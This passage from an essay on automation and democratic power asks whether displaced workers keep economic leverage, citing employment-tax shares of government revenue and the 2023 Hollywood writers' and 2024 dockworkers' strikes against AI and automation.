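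Low unemployment is also weak evidence that people still have leverage. If displaced workers moved into the personal services Imas expects, unemployment could stay at 4% while their power to disrupt the economy disappeared. *When The Future Doesn't Need Us* notes that services make up about 80% of the French economy, but strikes in other sectors can still paralyse the country, so office workers may benefit from leverage that lorry drivers and dockers provide. The essay concedes that this makes its theory hard to test, since democracies might look secure until machines replaced the last essential workers.

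Governments' reliance on taxes from work is a more direct measure. Dorrell puts employment taxes at just over 67% of government revenue in the United States in 2024 and 46% in Britain. Another is whether strikes still win concessions. Hollywood screenwriters won limits on the use of AI in 2023 after almost five months on strike. American dockworkers struck the following year for a total ban on automated gates, cranes and lorries, and won protection against fully automated equipment but not the ban.
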